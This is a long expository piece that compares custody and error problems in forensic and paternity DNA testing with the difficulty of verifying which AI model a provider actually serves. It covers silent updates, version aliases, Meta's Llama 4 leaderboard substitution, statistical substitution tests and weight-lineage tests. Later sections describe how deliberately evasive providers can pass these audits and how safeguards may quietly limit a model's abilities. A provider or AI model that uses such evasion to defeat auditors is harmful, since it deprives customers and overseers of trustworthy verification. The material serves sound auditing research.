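The number of samples tested is a better basis for an error rate. *Toward a European standard for elimination DNA databases* (Nogel, 2026) cites an Austrian study that found 347 contamination incidents in about 46,000 crime-scene samples over 17 years, or 0.75%. The detection rate rose after Austria introduced a database of police profiles and automated the comparison, so some earlier incidents had probably gone unnoticed. About 9.7% of the registered officers were linked to at least one incident.

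In Norway, researchers compared the profiles of 51 police officers with about 25,500 samples from past cases. They found 16 contamination events that nobody had noticed. They also showed that DNA on the outside of an evidence bag can reach a sterile swab during ordinary handling, so an unbroken seal does not rule out contamination.

Contamination can also happen before custody begins. Police in Germany, Austria and France found the same woman's DNA at more than 40 crime scenes, including a homicide scene. She became known as the Phantom of Heilbronn. The DNA had got onto the collection swabs at the factory, so even a perfect record starting at the crime scene would not have explained the matches.

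These rates do not carry over to paternity tests. A crime-scene sample may contain so little DNA that a small amount of an officer's DNA can distort it, while a cheek swab normally holds plenty of the donor's DNA. A staff database also would not reveal that a laboratory had swapped two customers' swabs, because neither customer is in it.

### Errors in proficiency tests

In a proficiency test, a company sends laboratories samples whose correct results it already knows. *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Bille, Coble and colleagues, 2022) examined the results of one American supplier's forensic tests from 2018 to 2021. Each test included reference samples from a supposed victim and a supposed suspect, and two samples from a mock crime. Participants stated whether each person could have contributed to each crime sample, making four comparisons per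 test.

In 74,616 comparisons there were 43 false negatives and 6 false positives, or about 0.06% and 0.008%. Most were not mistakes in the usual sense. Bille and colleagues traced them to 47 occurrences, and in 38 of these the participant had used a method that could not detect one person's DNA, had reported only the male part of a mixture or had judged a faint component unsuitable for comparison. That leaves nine:

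- five in which the participant apparently ticked the wrong box;
- one possible contamination;
- one apparent sample switch;
- two with no known cause.

A participant's results revealed the switch because they reported a mixture for a reference sample that came from one person, and one person's DNA for a crime sample that was a mixture. If both samples had come from single donors, only somebody who knew the right answers would have spotted it.

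One switch in 18,654 completed tests is not far from the rate of one in 10,000 invented for the earlier example of swapped samples. But a single event is very weak evidence, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one in 740,000 tests to one in 3,300. Most switches in paternity cases would produce a false exclusion, because a stranger's sample rarely matches.

Bille and colleagues themselves argue that such figures are currently a poor measure of overall reliability. Anyone may take the tests, including trainees and researchers, and in real cases a second scientist's review would probably catch many of the errors. But participants know they are being tested and may take more care than usual. The samples also arrive from the supplier with correct labels, so the results don't measure mistakes or fraud at collection.

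Laboratories can check their own work for switched samples. The paternity laboratory in *Mutation at the Human D1S80 Minisatellite Locus* took four swabs from each person and prepared the DNA twice, independently. Its sets of markers shared one locus, usually D1S80, so staff could check that different runs gave the same result there. These checks can reveal that somebody mixed up two tubes in the laboratory, but not that an impostor gave the swabs.

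In *Usage of DNA Fingerprinting Technology to Check Sample Error and Contamination*, Qin, Forster and colleagues (2022) applied a similar check to cancer tests. Staff often do not notice when they put a sample in the wrong well of a plate, so the laboratory compared an STR profile of the liquid left over after a test with the original sample. In one batch, a patient listed as having "MF" tested positive for a mutation that is unusual in mycosis fungoides, a skin lymphoma, while another patient tested negative for a mutation that is usual in their disease. The laboratory suspected a switch, but the profiles showed that the samples were the right ones. The mistake was in reading the label "MF", which stood for myelofibrosis, a different disease in which the mutation is common.

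### An analyst who deleted data

These checks work only if analysts report what they find, and Yvonne "Missy" Woods, a DNA analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI), often did not. The First Judicial District Attorney's Office's *Former CBI Lab Analyst Missy Woods Pleads Guilty* (2026) dates her criminal conduct from 2008 to 2023 and refers to evidence that she altered or deleted data from critical parts of the quality-control process. AP's *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* reports that prosecutors accused her of doing this to speed up testing. Her false reports went to 24 law enforcement agencies, as Wu reported in *Crime lab analyst altered DNA evidence in hundreds of cases, prosecutors say*.

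Woods pleaded guilty to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant. On 8 September 2026 a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison.

An intern found the problem in September 2023 while collecting old data for a research project. Before making a profile, a laboratory measures how much DNA a sample contains. The instrument counts the copying cycles needed before the DNA becomes detectable and calculates the quantity from that count. In one of Woods's cases from 2018, the file had a count for male DNA but no quantity. The manufacturer confirmed that the instrument cannot produce a count without a quantity, so somebody must have removed the quantity.

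The bureau's internal investigation, Hassenstab's *Report of Investigation* (2024), lists several patterns in the analyst's work. In some cases she had deleted data and wrongly reported that there was no male DNA. In others she may have tampered with reagent blanks, control tubes that go through the whole process without a sample. DNA in a blank is a sign of contamination, which tampering with the blank can hide.

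The laboratory had written procedures, a quality manager and technical reviewers, and the reviewers had caught Woods once before. In July 2018 a reviewer compared her worksheet with data taken directly from the instrument and found values missing. According to a manager's notes, Woods noticed a result that called for another step, did not want to go back and do it, and deleted the values. The bureau took her off casework but let her return that November. In 2021 the quality manager closed the review after a supervisor confirmed there had been no further instances.

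The reviewer found the deletions in 2018 by checking the instrument's own data. Woods controlled the worksheet, so a reviewer who read only that would have seen nothing wrong. The case management system also recorded differences between the versions of a worksheet that analysts uploaded, but that log is useful only if somebody reads it. Falsifying these reports did not require swapping a sample, and a complete list of who had held each item would not have revealed the deletions.

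By January 2024 investigators knew of 652 affected cases. Colorado Politics' *Disgraced ex CBI analyst Missy Woods sentenced to prison in DNA scandal* (2026) gives a later total of 1,045 problems, affecting about one in ten of the cases she worked on over 29 years. It also reports that colleagues had raised concerns in 2014 as well as 2018. The review took up so much staff time that the wait for tests on sexual assault evidence rose to more than 500 days.

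Even that total may be too low, because the bureau left out the case of Michael Clark, whom a jury convicted of murder in 2012. An independent laboratory retested DNA from the case, and its results were inconsistent with some of Woods's conclusions. A court threw out the conviction in 2025, after Clark had spent more than 12 years in prison, and he now faces a retrial.

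## What public records show about which AI model was evaluated

Investigators in Colorado could reconstruct part of what Woods had done because the laboratory still held data from her old cases. Outsiders who want to check an AI safety report usually have only the documents the provider publishes and whatever its API returns.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether this is enough to link the model in a safety report to the model that customers use. They studied nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They found that an outsider could not verify the link for any of them.

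They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. A provider can make such a change without altering the weights by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text), adjusting a classifier (a separate program that blocks some requests or answers), or sending requests to a different model.

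### How Abraham and Bucknall scored the providers

Their scorecard has 29 questions on seven topics, including version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety evaluations and released versions. Four more questions apply only to hosts, which are companies that run models for customers, including models that others developed. Of the seven hosts, three are cloud services from big technology companies (Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI), and the others are Replicate, Groq, Together AI and Fireworks AI.

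A single rater answered the questions from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not rescore the providers. Where every provider scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples. Two independent sets of scores would have been better, because disagreements would have shown how much the scores depended on one person's judgement.

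Abraham and Bucknall set three conditions for an established chain of custody:

1. The safety report names a unique identifier for the version that the evaluators tested.
2. Customers can still use that version through the API.
3. The report describes the method in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the evaluation.

The second condition matters for the same reason that paternity laboratories keep their samples: nobody can retest something that is gone.

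| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety figures, such as refusal rates | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a way to choose a version that will not silently change | 5 of 9 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1 of 9, in part |
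| Lets an outsider link an API response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to particular versions | 0 of 9 |

The total scores do not measure custody well, because they also include points for things like long notice before a model's retirement. OpenAI has the highest total, 23 points out of 37, but does not name the snapshot it evaluated. Anthropic, with 20 points, is the only provider that does so even partly.

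The number of providers that restrict benchmarking depends on how their terms are read. Only Cohere's terms explicitly forbid it. Five other providers have broader clauses against using the service to compete with them, which the rater also counted as restrictions. On a narrower reading, eight of the nine providers would permit benchmarking. Eight providers keep a changelog, but the paper gives both three and four as the number that record changes in the behaviour of existing models.

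### Aliases and snapshot identifiers

A snapshot identifier always refers to one fixed version of a served model, while the provider can change which version an alias refers to. An alias may be convenient for customers because they get improvements without editing their software, but it is a bad label for a test result.

DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Over 19 months, it changed the model behind that name across ten documented releases. Two evaluators who tested "deepseek-chat" a year apart could therefore have tested different models and published conflicting but correct results. DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, so the changes were not silent in the study's sense, and a reader who knows the date of a test can look up which version DeepSeek was serving. An evaluation record therefore needs a date as much as the record of a cheek swab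 does.

OpenAI published a 40-page safety report on GPT-5, which it calls a system card, with detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The card does not specify which of the dated snapshots in the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced those results. OpenAI may well have tested the launch version, but the documents don't establish that.

Anthropic comes closest to identifying which model it tested. It has given each model a fixed identifier since the Claude 4.6 generation, and it states in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give only partial credit because some of the card's figures come from other snapshots.

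Anthropic still scores zero for letting an outsider link an API response to an evaluation. That seems harsh, since the criterion as worded is whether public information allows someone to match the served model to a published evaluation, and a customer can do that for Opus 4.7 by taking Anthropic's word. But Abraham and Bucknall want a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the API are those that Anthropic evaluated. A family court also takes a sampler's word for the identity of a sample, but the sampler is independent of the parties, whereas only the provider vouches for the identity of the model.

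Most of the documents the study cites date from May 2026 or earlier, so the count of one in nine predates the system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

### One name, several services

A fixed version of a model can behave differently depending on where a customer uses it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to GPT-5 conversations that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compact four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. None of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses.

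Replicate describes a similar difference between its own website and its API. On the website, a safety checker screens the pictures that the image model SDXL produces, but API customers can switch the checker off. A test through the API with the checker off could therefore find unsafe pictures that the website would block.

Retirement dates also differ between providers. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. An evaluator who missed the first date could still have retested the model on Bedrock, though under Amazon's settings.

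### What Replicate's hashes establish

Abraham and Bucknall argue that better identification is already possible, and give Replicate as the strongest example. Its customers use a program called Cog to package a model's code and supporting software, sometimes with the weights. Each published version has a 64-character ID, which Abraham and Bucknall describe as a hash of the content. They are only partly right to conclude that an evaluator who records this ID can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one.

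When someone uploads a model with the program Cog, Cog computes the hash on the uploader's side and prints it after a successful upload, according to *feat*, the developers' notes on a new Cog feature. Outsiders can check the hash of a public package. For example, Replicate's page for a little-used image model, *joshelgar / rssmrry*, gives a command that fetches the package by its hash and runs it on the reader's own computer.

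Outsiders cannot check what runs on Replicate's computers. The Replicate API includes the version ID, a hash, in its record of each request, but Replicate itself fills in that field. If Replicate ran another package under the same ID, by fraud or by mistake, the customer would get answers from the wrong model with the expected hash. Nothing suggests that Replicate does this.

The hash may also leave out the weights. Replicate's *build-models*, a set of instructions for people who package models, recommends including weights in the package if they take up less than 5 gigabytes and downloading large weights from a web address each time the model starts. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each fills 140 gigabytes, so under this advice the hash would cover the address of the weights but not the weights. The sample code doesn't check the downloaded file against a stored hash, so whoever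 controls the address could replace the weights without changing the version ID.

The code can also differ. *Model Storage & Images*, an unsigned technical comparison of Replicate with a service called Workers AI, describes a start-up script that updates the download program and sometimes upgrades Cog. If a model's publisher uses Cog's new feature, each set of weights gets its own hash, which deals with part of the problem.

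Customers use Replicate's more than 100 *Official models* without specifying a version, and Replicate keeps the models up to date, so their names are aliases. Old hashes can also stop working, since publishers can delete versions, and the version list for *bfirsh/resnet*, an image classifier, marks two as disabled. Replicate deletes the inputs and outputs of API requests after an hour by default, so evaluators have to save their own copies.

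Replicate scored three on the four questions for hosts, the same as five other hosts. A hash and a name that the host promises not to change earn equal credit on those questions. The promise is weaker evidence than a hash, because nobody can recompute a name from a file.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. It ranks the models by scores based on these votes. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for the Maverick model, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the model on LMArena was not the one Meta had released.

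Meta had submitted "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version optimised for conversation, to LMArena. It ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), and fifth when LMArena corrected for the length and formatting of answers. On 12 April the released version ranked 32nd. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons.

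The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality because scores on LMArena were often very close together, as The Decoder reports. It also notes that some older models ranked above popular ones from Anthropic. The difference between second and fifth place suggests that presentation accounted for only part of the experimental version's advantage, unless LMArena's correction missed some of the effect.

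Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said users were reporting uneven quality because services had not finished setting up the released model, and he denied that Meta had trained on test questions. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the released version to its ranking and tightened its policies.

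LMArena's rules did not forbid customised models, and the label "Experimental" was accurate. The substitution happened in Meta's announcement, which used one version's score to promote another. The same mistake could occur in paternity testing if a laboratory reported correctly on a blood sample and somebody then cited the report as evidence about a different man.

People discovered the mismatch within days, partly because Meta had released the weights, so anyone could run the public version and compare. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own API, testers might still have noticed different answers, but they could not have ruled out a change in the system prompt.

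### Safety reports that cover more than one version

Developers do much of their safety testing before release, when they may still be training the model. For some dangerous abilities, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 gives the highest result across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. These versions are worth testing because someone may find a way around the safeguards or steal the weights, and the highest score is a cautious estimate of what could then happen.

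The highest score among a model's snapshots may not be the released model's score. Suppose three snapshots score 40, 55 and 48 on a test, and the developer releases the third but reports 55. An outsider who repeats the test and gets 48 can't tell whether the developer has changed the model since the report or never released the snapshot that scored 55. A list of all three scores, each with its snapshot, would let the outsider tell which happened.

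Anthropic's later model names indicate which safeguards apply. Its system card describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block certain work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next pair, describes the same arrangement. Unlike deepseek-chat, a single name that covered many sets of weights, Fable and Mythos share one set. A hash of the weights alone could not distinguish them, so a custody record also has to identify the safeguards.

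For the 5.1 models, Anthropic reports that METR, an outside group that tests AI systems, reached findings consistent with one of Anthropic's own risk assessments. To apply METR's findings to the public service, a reader needs to know whether METR tested Fable, Mythos or an earlier checkpoint.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in the Agents' Last Exam test when evaluators ran it through the ordinary service. The service flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. It recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the response, so anyone who saved only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work. The evaluators noticed the switch and reported separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone.

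Anthropic had disclosed this behaviour. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic tells users about every such switch and expects fewer than 5% of interactions to trigger one. A difficult science test will contain far more flagged questions than ordinary use, so the 35% figure is consistent with that estimate.

Some safeguards were harder to notice. A commenter on Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quoted Anthropic as saying that it had limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI models, and that these limits "will not be visible to the user". An outsider who tested that ability could mistake a low score for the best the model can do. In its *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that it used training to add a way of adjusting the model for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Evaluators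 who repeatedly ask dangerous questions might be among them, so it would be sensible for their reports to state what kind of account they used.

Developers can also mix up their own models. The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected two typos in model names. Misattributing the quotation was like putting the wrong label on a sample tube. Readers know about the mistake only because Anthropic lists its corrections at the front of the card.

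### Reasons to change a served model

Providers often change a model's behaviour to make it safer. Testing before the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the models' responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that the models needed improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic reports that it largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chatbot website. Providers should fix such faults even if the service then no longer matches an evaluation. But customers who use the API write their own system prompts, so results from the corrected website would not apply to them.

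Other reasons are more mundane. Replicate mentions retraining on new data, bug fixes and updates to supporting software. DeepSeek kept the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder when it moved both to a new model, DeepSeek V2.5, so that customers' existing programs would keep working. A provider may also have a security reason to withhold the details of a new classifier, since a precise description could help people evade it, but that doesn't justify withholding the fact or date of the change.

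### What outsiders cannot tell

*Silent Updates* reports no case of a provider making a silent update. Its examples of aliases that moved come from the providers' own documentation. Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score means a lack of disclosure that outsiders can verify, and is not evidence of misconduct. A provider that scores zero might keep a perfect internal record and serve exactly the model it evaluated. Meta's total of 8 points is especially hard to interpret, because during parts of the study customers needed preview access or a place on a waiting list to use its API.

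Good disclosure is equally weak evidence that a provider has not substituted another model. A provider could publish a snapshot identifier and return it with every response while running a cheaper model. Researchers have developed statistical methods to detect some changes from the model's answers.

A different score doesn't prove that the model changed either, because the evaluator may have changed its methods. Soon after Llama 4 came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder, its overall score for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, rose from 36 to 43. Someone who didn't know about the new scoring rule might have concluded that Meta had replaced the model.

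Outsiders who investigate by testing a model may also break the provider's terms. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause against competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

They also propose three triggers to replace vague legal terms such as "material change":

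- A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in its answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component such as the system prompt, a classifier or the routing would require disclosure within a fixed period.

Outsiders could check the first two by testing the model, although a provider might tune it to behave consistently on the prompts used in those tests. The third would cover changes that tests miss, but only if the provider reported them honestly.

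## Experiments on identifying a model by its outputs or weights

Researchers have run controlled experiments to measure how well outsiders can detect a changed model. The experimenter chooses which model produces each answer, and so knows whether the test result is correct.

### Substitution as a hypothesis test

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question gets varied answers. One answer therefore rarely identifies a model. An auditor has to collect many answers and check whether they look like samples from the claimed model.

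Cai and colleagues set this out as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the service gives every possible answer with the same probability as the claimed model would. The auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, and flags the service if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%. Two kinds of error are possible:

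- A false positive is an honest service that the test flags.
- A false negative is a substitution that the test misses.

The share of substitutions that a test catches is its power, so a test with 77% power has a false-negative rate of 23%.

If substitution is rare, most of the services flagged by a test with a 5% false-positive rate can be honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 services substitute models, and an auditor tests all of them with 77% power. The test flags about 8 of the 10 dishonest services and about 50 of the 990 honest ones, so only 13% of the flagged services are dishonest. The calculation is the same as for paternity, with a likelihood ratio of 0.77/0.05, or about 15, and a prior of 0.01. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, 89% of the flagged services would be dishonest.

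Repeating the test on flagged services would help if honest services failed only by chance. Two flags in a row would then mean a 71% probability of substitution. But an honest service that fails because of how it runs the model will fail again.

### The two-sample test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from a service with answers from a reference copy of the model. They measure the distance between the two sets with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In their main experiments the test works like this:

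1. The auditor chooses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia.
2. The auditor collects 250 continuations of up to 50 tokens from the reference copy and 250 from the service, an average of ten per prompt.
3. For each pair of continuations of the same prompt, a program counts the positions where both have the same token.
4. The program averages these counts for pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the service's sample and pairs with one continuation from each. The MMD is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
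5. The program pools the samples, splits them at random and recalculates the MMD many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the real one.

Suppose that two continuations from the reference copy share 12 tokens on average, and so do two from the service. If the same model wrote both samples, a mixed pair should also share about 12, and the MMD is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If mixed pairs share only 9, it is 6. (For most of their results, Gao and colleagues replaced step 5 with repeated fresh samples from the reference copy, but the random splits gave the same trends.)

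At a 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. Its power was much lower when the copy differed only in running at 16 bits instead of 32. It detected every swap between different models except some pairs within Meta's Llama family, for which its power was about 75%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training examples, even when those examples were code and the test used Wikipedia.

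### Quantised copies and mixed traffic

Cai and colleagues tried several kinds of test on substitutions that are harder to detect. In one, they trained classifiers to tell a model's writing from that of its 8-bit copy. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reported about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart and 80% for different sizes of one model.

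Asking models to identify themselves also failed. They usually named their family and developer correctly, but were right about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. Benchmark scores barely differed between a model and its compressed copy. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. An auditor couldn't rely on identical answers either, because commercial services and a local copy of the same model never matched exactly over 100 questions, even with random token selection switched off.

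The MMD test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, a much lower rate than Gao and colleagues had reported for such copies. It did better on larger models, but only if the copy answered most of the requests. When the copy answered a fifth of them, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag one that used only the original model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls substitution on only some requests "dilution".

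A copy this similar could still do harm, because a similar score on general knowledge doesn't show that it refuses the same dangerous requests. Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation might affect safety.

### What token probabilities add

Some APIs return token probabilities, which are far more informative than the text alone. If a change to a model lowers the probability of a word from 62% to 60%, an auditor who sees the probabilities can read the difference almost directly. With only the text, the auditor would need more than 9,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

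In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one token and compared the average log probabilities over repeated requests. They made 290 altered versions of five small open models and measured each test by its AUC, the probability that it scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, a short algebra exam 0.878 and the MMD test 0.670. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap, so the lead over the exam is uncertain. At GPT-4.1's prices, running their test every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the exam and $146 for the MMD test.

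The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It had more trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

Providers can prevent such tests by withholding the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities also vary with the software and processors that run the model, so a real difference may only mean that the provider has changed its hardware.

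### Honest providers with different settings

The most serious objection to many of these tests is that they compare a service with the claimed model in only one configuration. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection for coding agents, which are models that read, edit and run code for a user. The provider may turn the model's reasoning mode on or off, add a system prompt or change how randomly the software picks tokens, all without changing the model.

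Lu and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that an honest provider might use. When reasoning was switched off, the MMD test and two others flagged the honest service in every audit. Using their own measurements, Lu and colleagues flagged 68.6% of honest audits when they compared against the default configuration alone, and 1.4% when they compared against all nine.

Across six groups of experiments with open models, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false-positive rate from 23.7% to 37.0%. The false positives reflected real differences in behaviour that were not caused by a model substitution, and more data made the test more likely to detect those differences.

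A wider tolerance would not solve this, because three permitted configurations moved the agent's behaviour further from the default than three altered versions of the model did. Any tolerance wide enough to accept those configurations would also accept the altered versions.

CertClaim instead makes the permitted configurations part of the provider's claim:

1. The auditor lists the configurations and runs the claimed model in each one to collect reference data.
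2. The auditor gives the service coding tasks and short separate questions, then measures things such as the order of its actions, the number of calls it makes and its choice of tokens.
3. The auditor rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all the measurements.

The match must be in a single configuration because a substitute might act like the claimed model in one configuration and write like it in another.

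The experiments covered eight claimed models, 44 models in total and 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. CertClaim's average AUC was 0.992, while none of the six existing methods exceeded 0.77. CertClaim detected 97% of substitute models at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its weakest results were for merged models, which average the weights of the claimed model with those of a closely related model.

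Lu and colleagues report that CertClaim stayed within its 5% limit on false positives in all 18 combinations, but their criterion is lenient. They count a method as valid if the lower end of the confidence interval for its false-positive rate is 5% or less, so a measured rate of 7.1% for one model passed.

The guarantee also covers only the listed configurations. Lu and colleagues compiled the lists from public documents, so a provider with an unusual but honest configuration could fail. They permitted official 8-bit copies of two models but treated 4-bit copies as substitutes, which is a judgment about what the customer was promised and cannot be made from statistics.

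### Two cheaper tests

*API-TAIL* (October 2026) instead adjusts for the effect of settings. A program calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, then corrects for a general shift across all the answers, which a change of settings would usually cause. It counts the answers that still look surprising and compares the count with a threshold based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

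The developers tried the test on 26 commercial services that they classed as honest based on the providers' documents and a short check. The false-positive rate was at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 experiments, 200 requests gave at least 69% power to detect a service that substituted another model on a tenth of its requests. The previous release of the claimed model was the hardest substitute to detect. In one experiment, the test missed this substitute almost every time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. A provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

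In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a small set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so 50 answers to each of five questions make a usable fingerprint. For the four models whose costs they report, such an audit cost less than five cents and gave the right result more than 99.5% of the time.

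The method is also sensitive to settings. When Miao and colleagues told DeepSeek's Flash model to answer directly or in a particular format, the genuine model passed at most 1% of audits. A failed audit is therefore a reason to ask the provider what it changed, but not enough for an accusation.

### A hidden mark in the model's summaries

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs the provider's cooperation. Some services display a short summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor chooses a secret set of tokens for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those tokens more often. The auditor can later count the tokens in any summary without access to the provider's computers.

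In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the method caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the type of task, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It usually caught quantised copies of the three larger models, but it caught as few as 3.6% of summaries from the 8-bit copy of the smallest model. All four models were far smaller than leading commercial ones.

The mark identifies only the summary. If separate systems produce the summary and the answer, a genuine summary does not show which model wrote the answer.

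### Providers that try to pass

Deliberate evasion weakens all of these methods to some degree. CertClaim detected 96% of services that used one form of evasion and 90.5% of those that used another, but in a third experiment its detection rates for two close copies fell to 15% and 10%. Zhang and colleagues found that 63% of forged summaries passed in the worst case. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software test was reliable against a determined provider, and preferred hardware attestation where providers offer it. Later results are better but don't overturn that conclusion.

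### Comparing weights to find common descent

An auditor who can download a model's weights can also test whether it descends from another model. Developers often don't document a model's parentage. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that more than 60% of the models on the sharing site Hugging Face have no parent listed.

Cisco, the networking company, describes its free Model Provenance Kit as "a DNA test for AI models". The program first compares the designs of two models. If that is inconclusive, it takes five measurements from the weights, including how the internal representations of different tokens relate to each other and how closely the weights in corresponding layers match. It combines these measurements into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for a common origin.

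Cisco tested the program on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs, and the program misclassified four of them. All four involved drastic changes, such as cutting a model from 12 layers to 4 or replacing its vocabulary. The first stage looks weak, because Cisco treats identical design specifications as enough to call two models related even though it warns that independently trained models often share a design. The program correctly distinguished Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of the same design.

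A score of 0.9 from this program does not mean a 90% probability of common descent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) offers statistics closer to those of a paternity test. Each layer of a neural network contains many small computing units in an arbitrary order. Because training starts from random weights, unit 17 in one model has no more in common with unit 17 in an independent model than with that model's unit 500. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves each unit in its place.

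The test therefore pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs follow the original order. For independent models the pairing is random, so the test gives an exact p-value.

Zhu and colleagues applied this test to all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model that was trained on a further 750 billion tokens. This version of the test assumes that nobody has disguised the relationship. A second version drops that assumption and works on models with different designs, but its p-values are not exact.

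A small p-value does not show which model came first, or whether both were derived from a third. Likewise, the STR profiles in Re J did not show which person was the parent. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish more finely between independent models, models of different sizes from one series, and models fine-tuned from a shared base.

Estimates of error rates for lineage tests are still rough. Bin Adil and Aamir report no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs, but that result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.8%.

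### Same file, same behaviour, same ancestry

"The same model" can mean the same file, the same behaviour or the same ancestry, and two models can match in one of these ways but not the others.

| Comparison | Same file? | Same behaviour? | Same ancestry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights with different system prompts | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| A model and its 8-bit copy | No | Nearly | Yes |
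| A model and a version altered to stop refusing requests | No | No | Yes |
| A model and another trained from scratch on its answers | No | Possibly similar | No |

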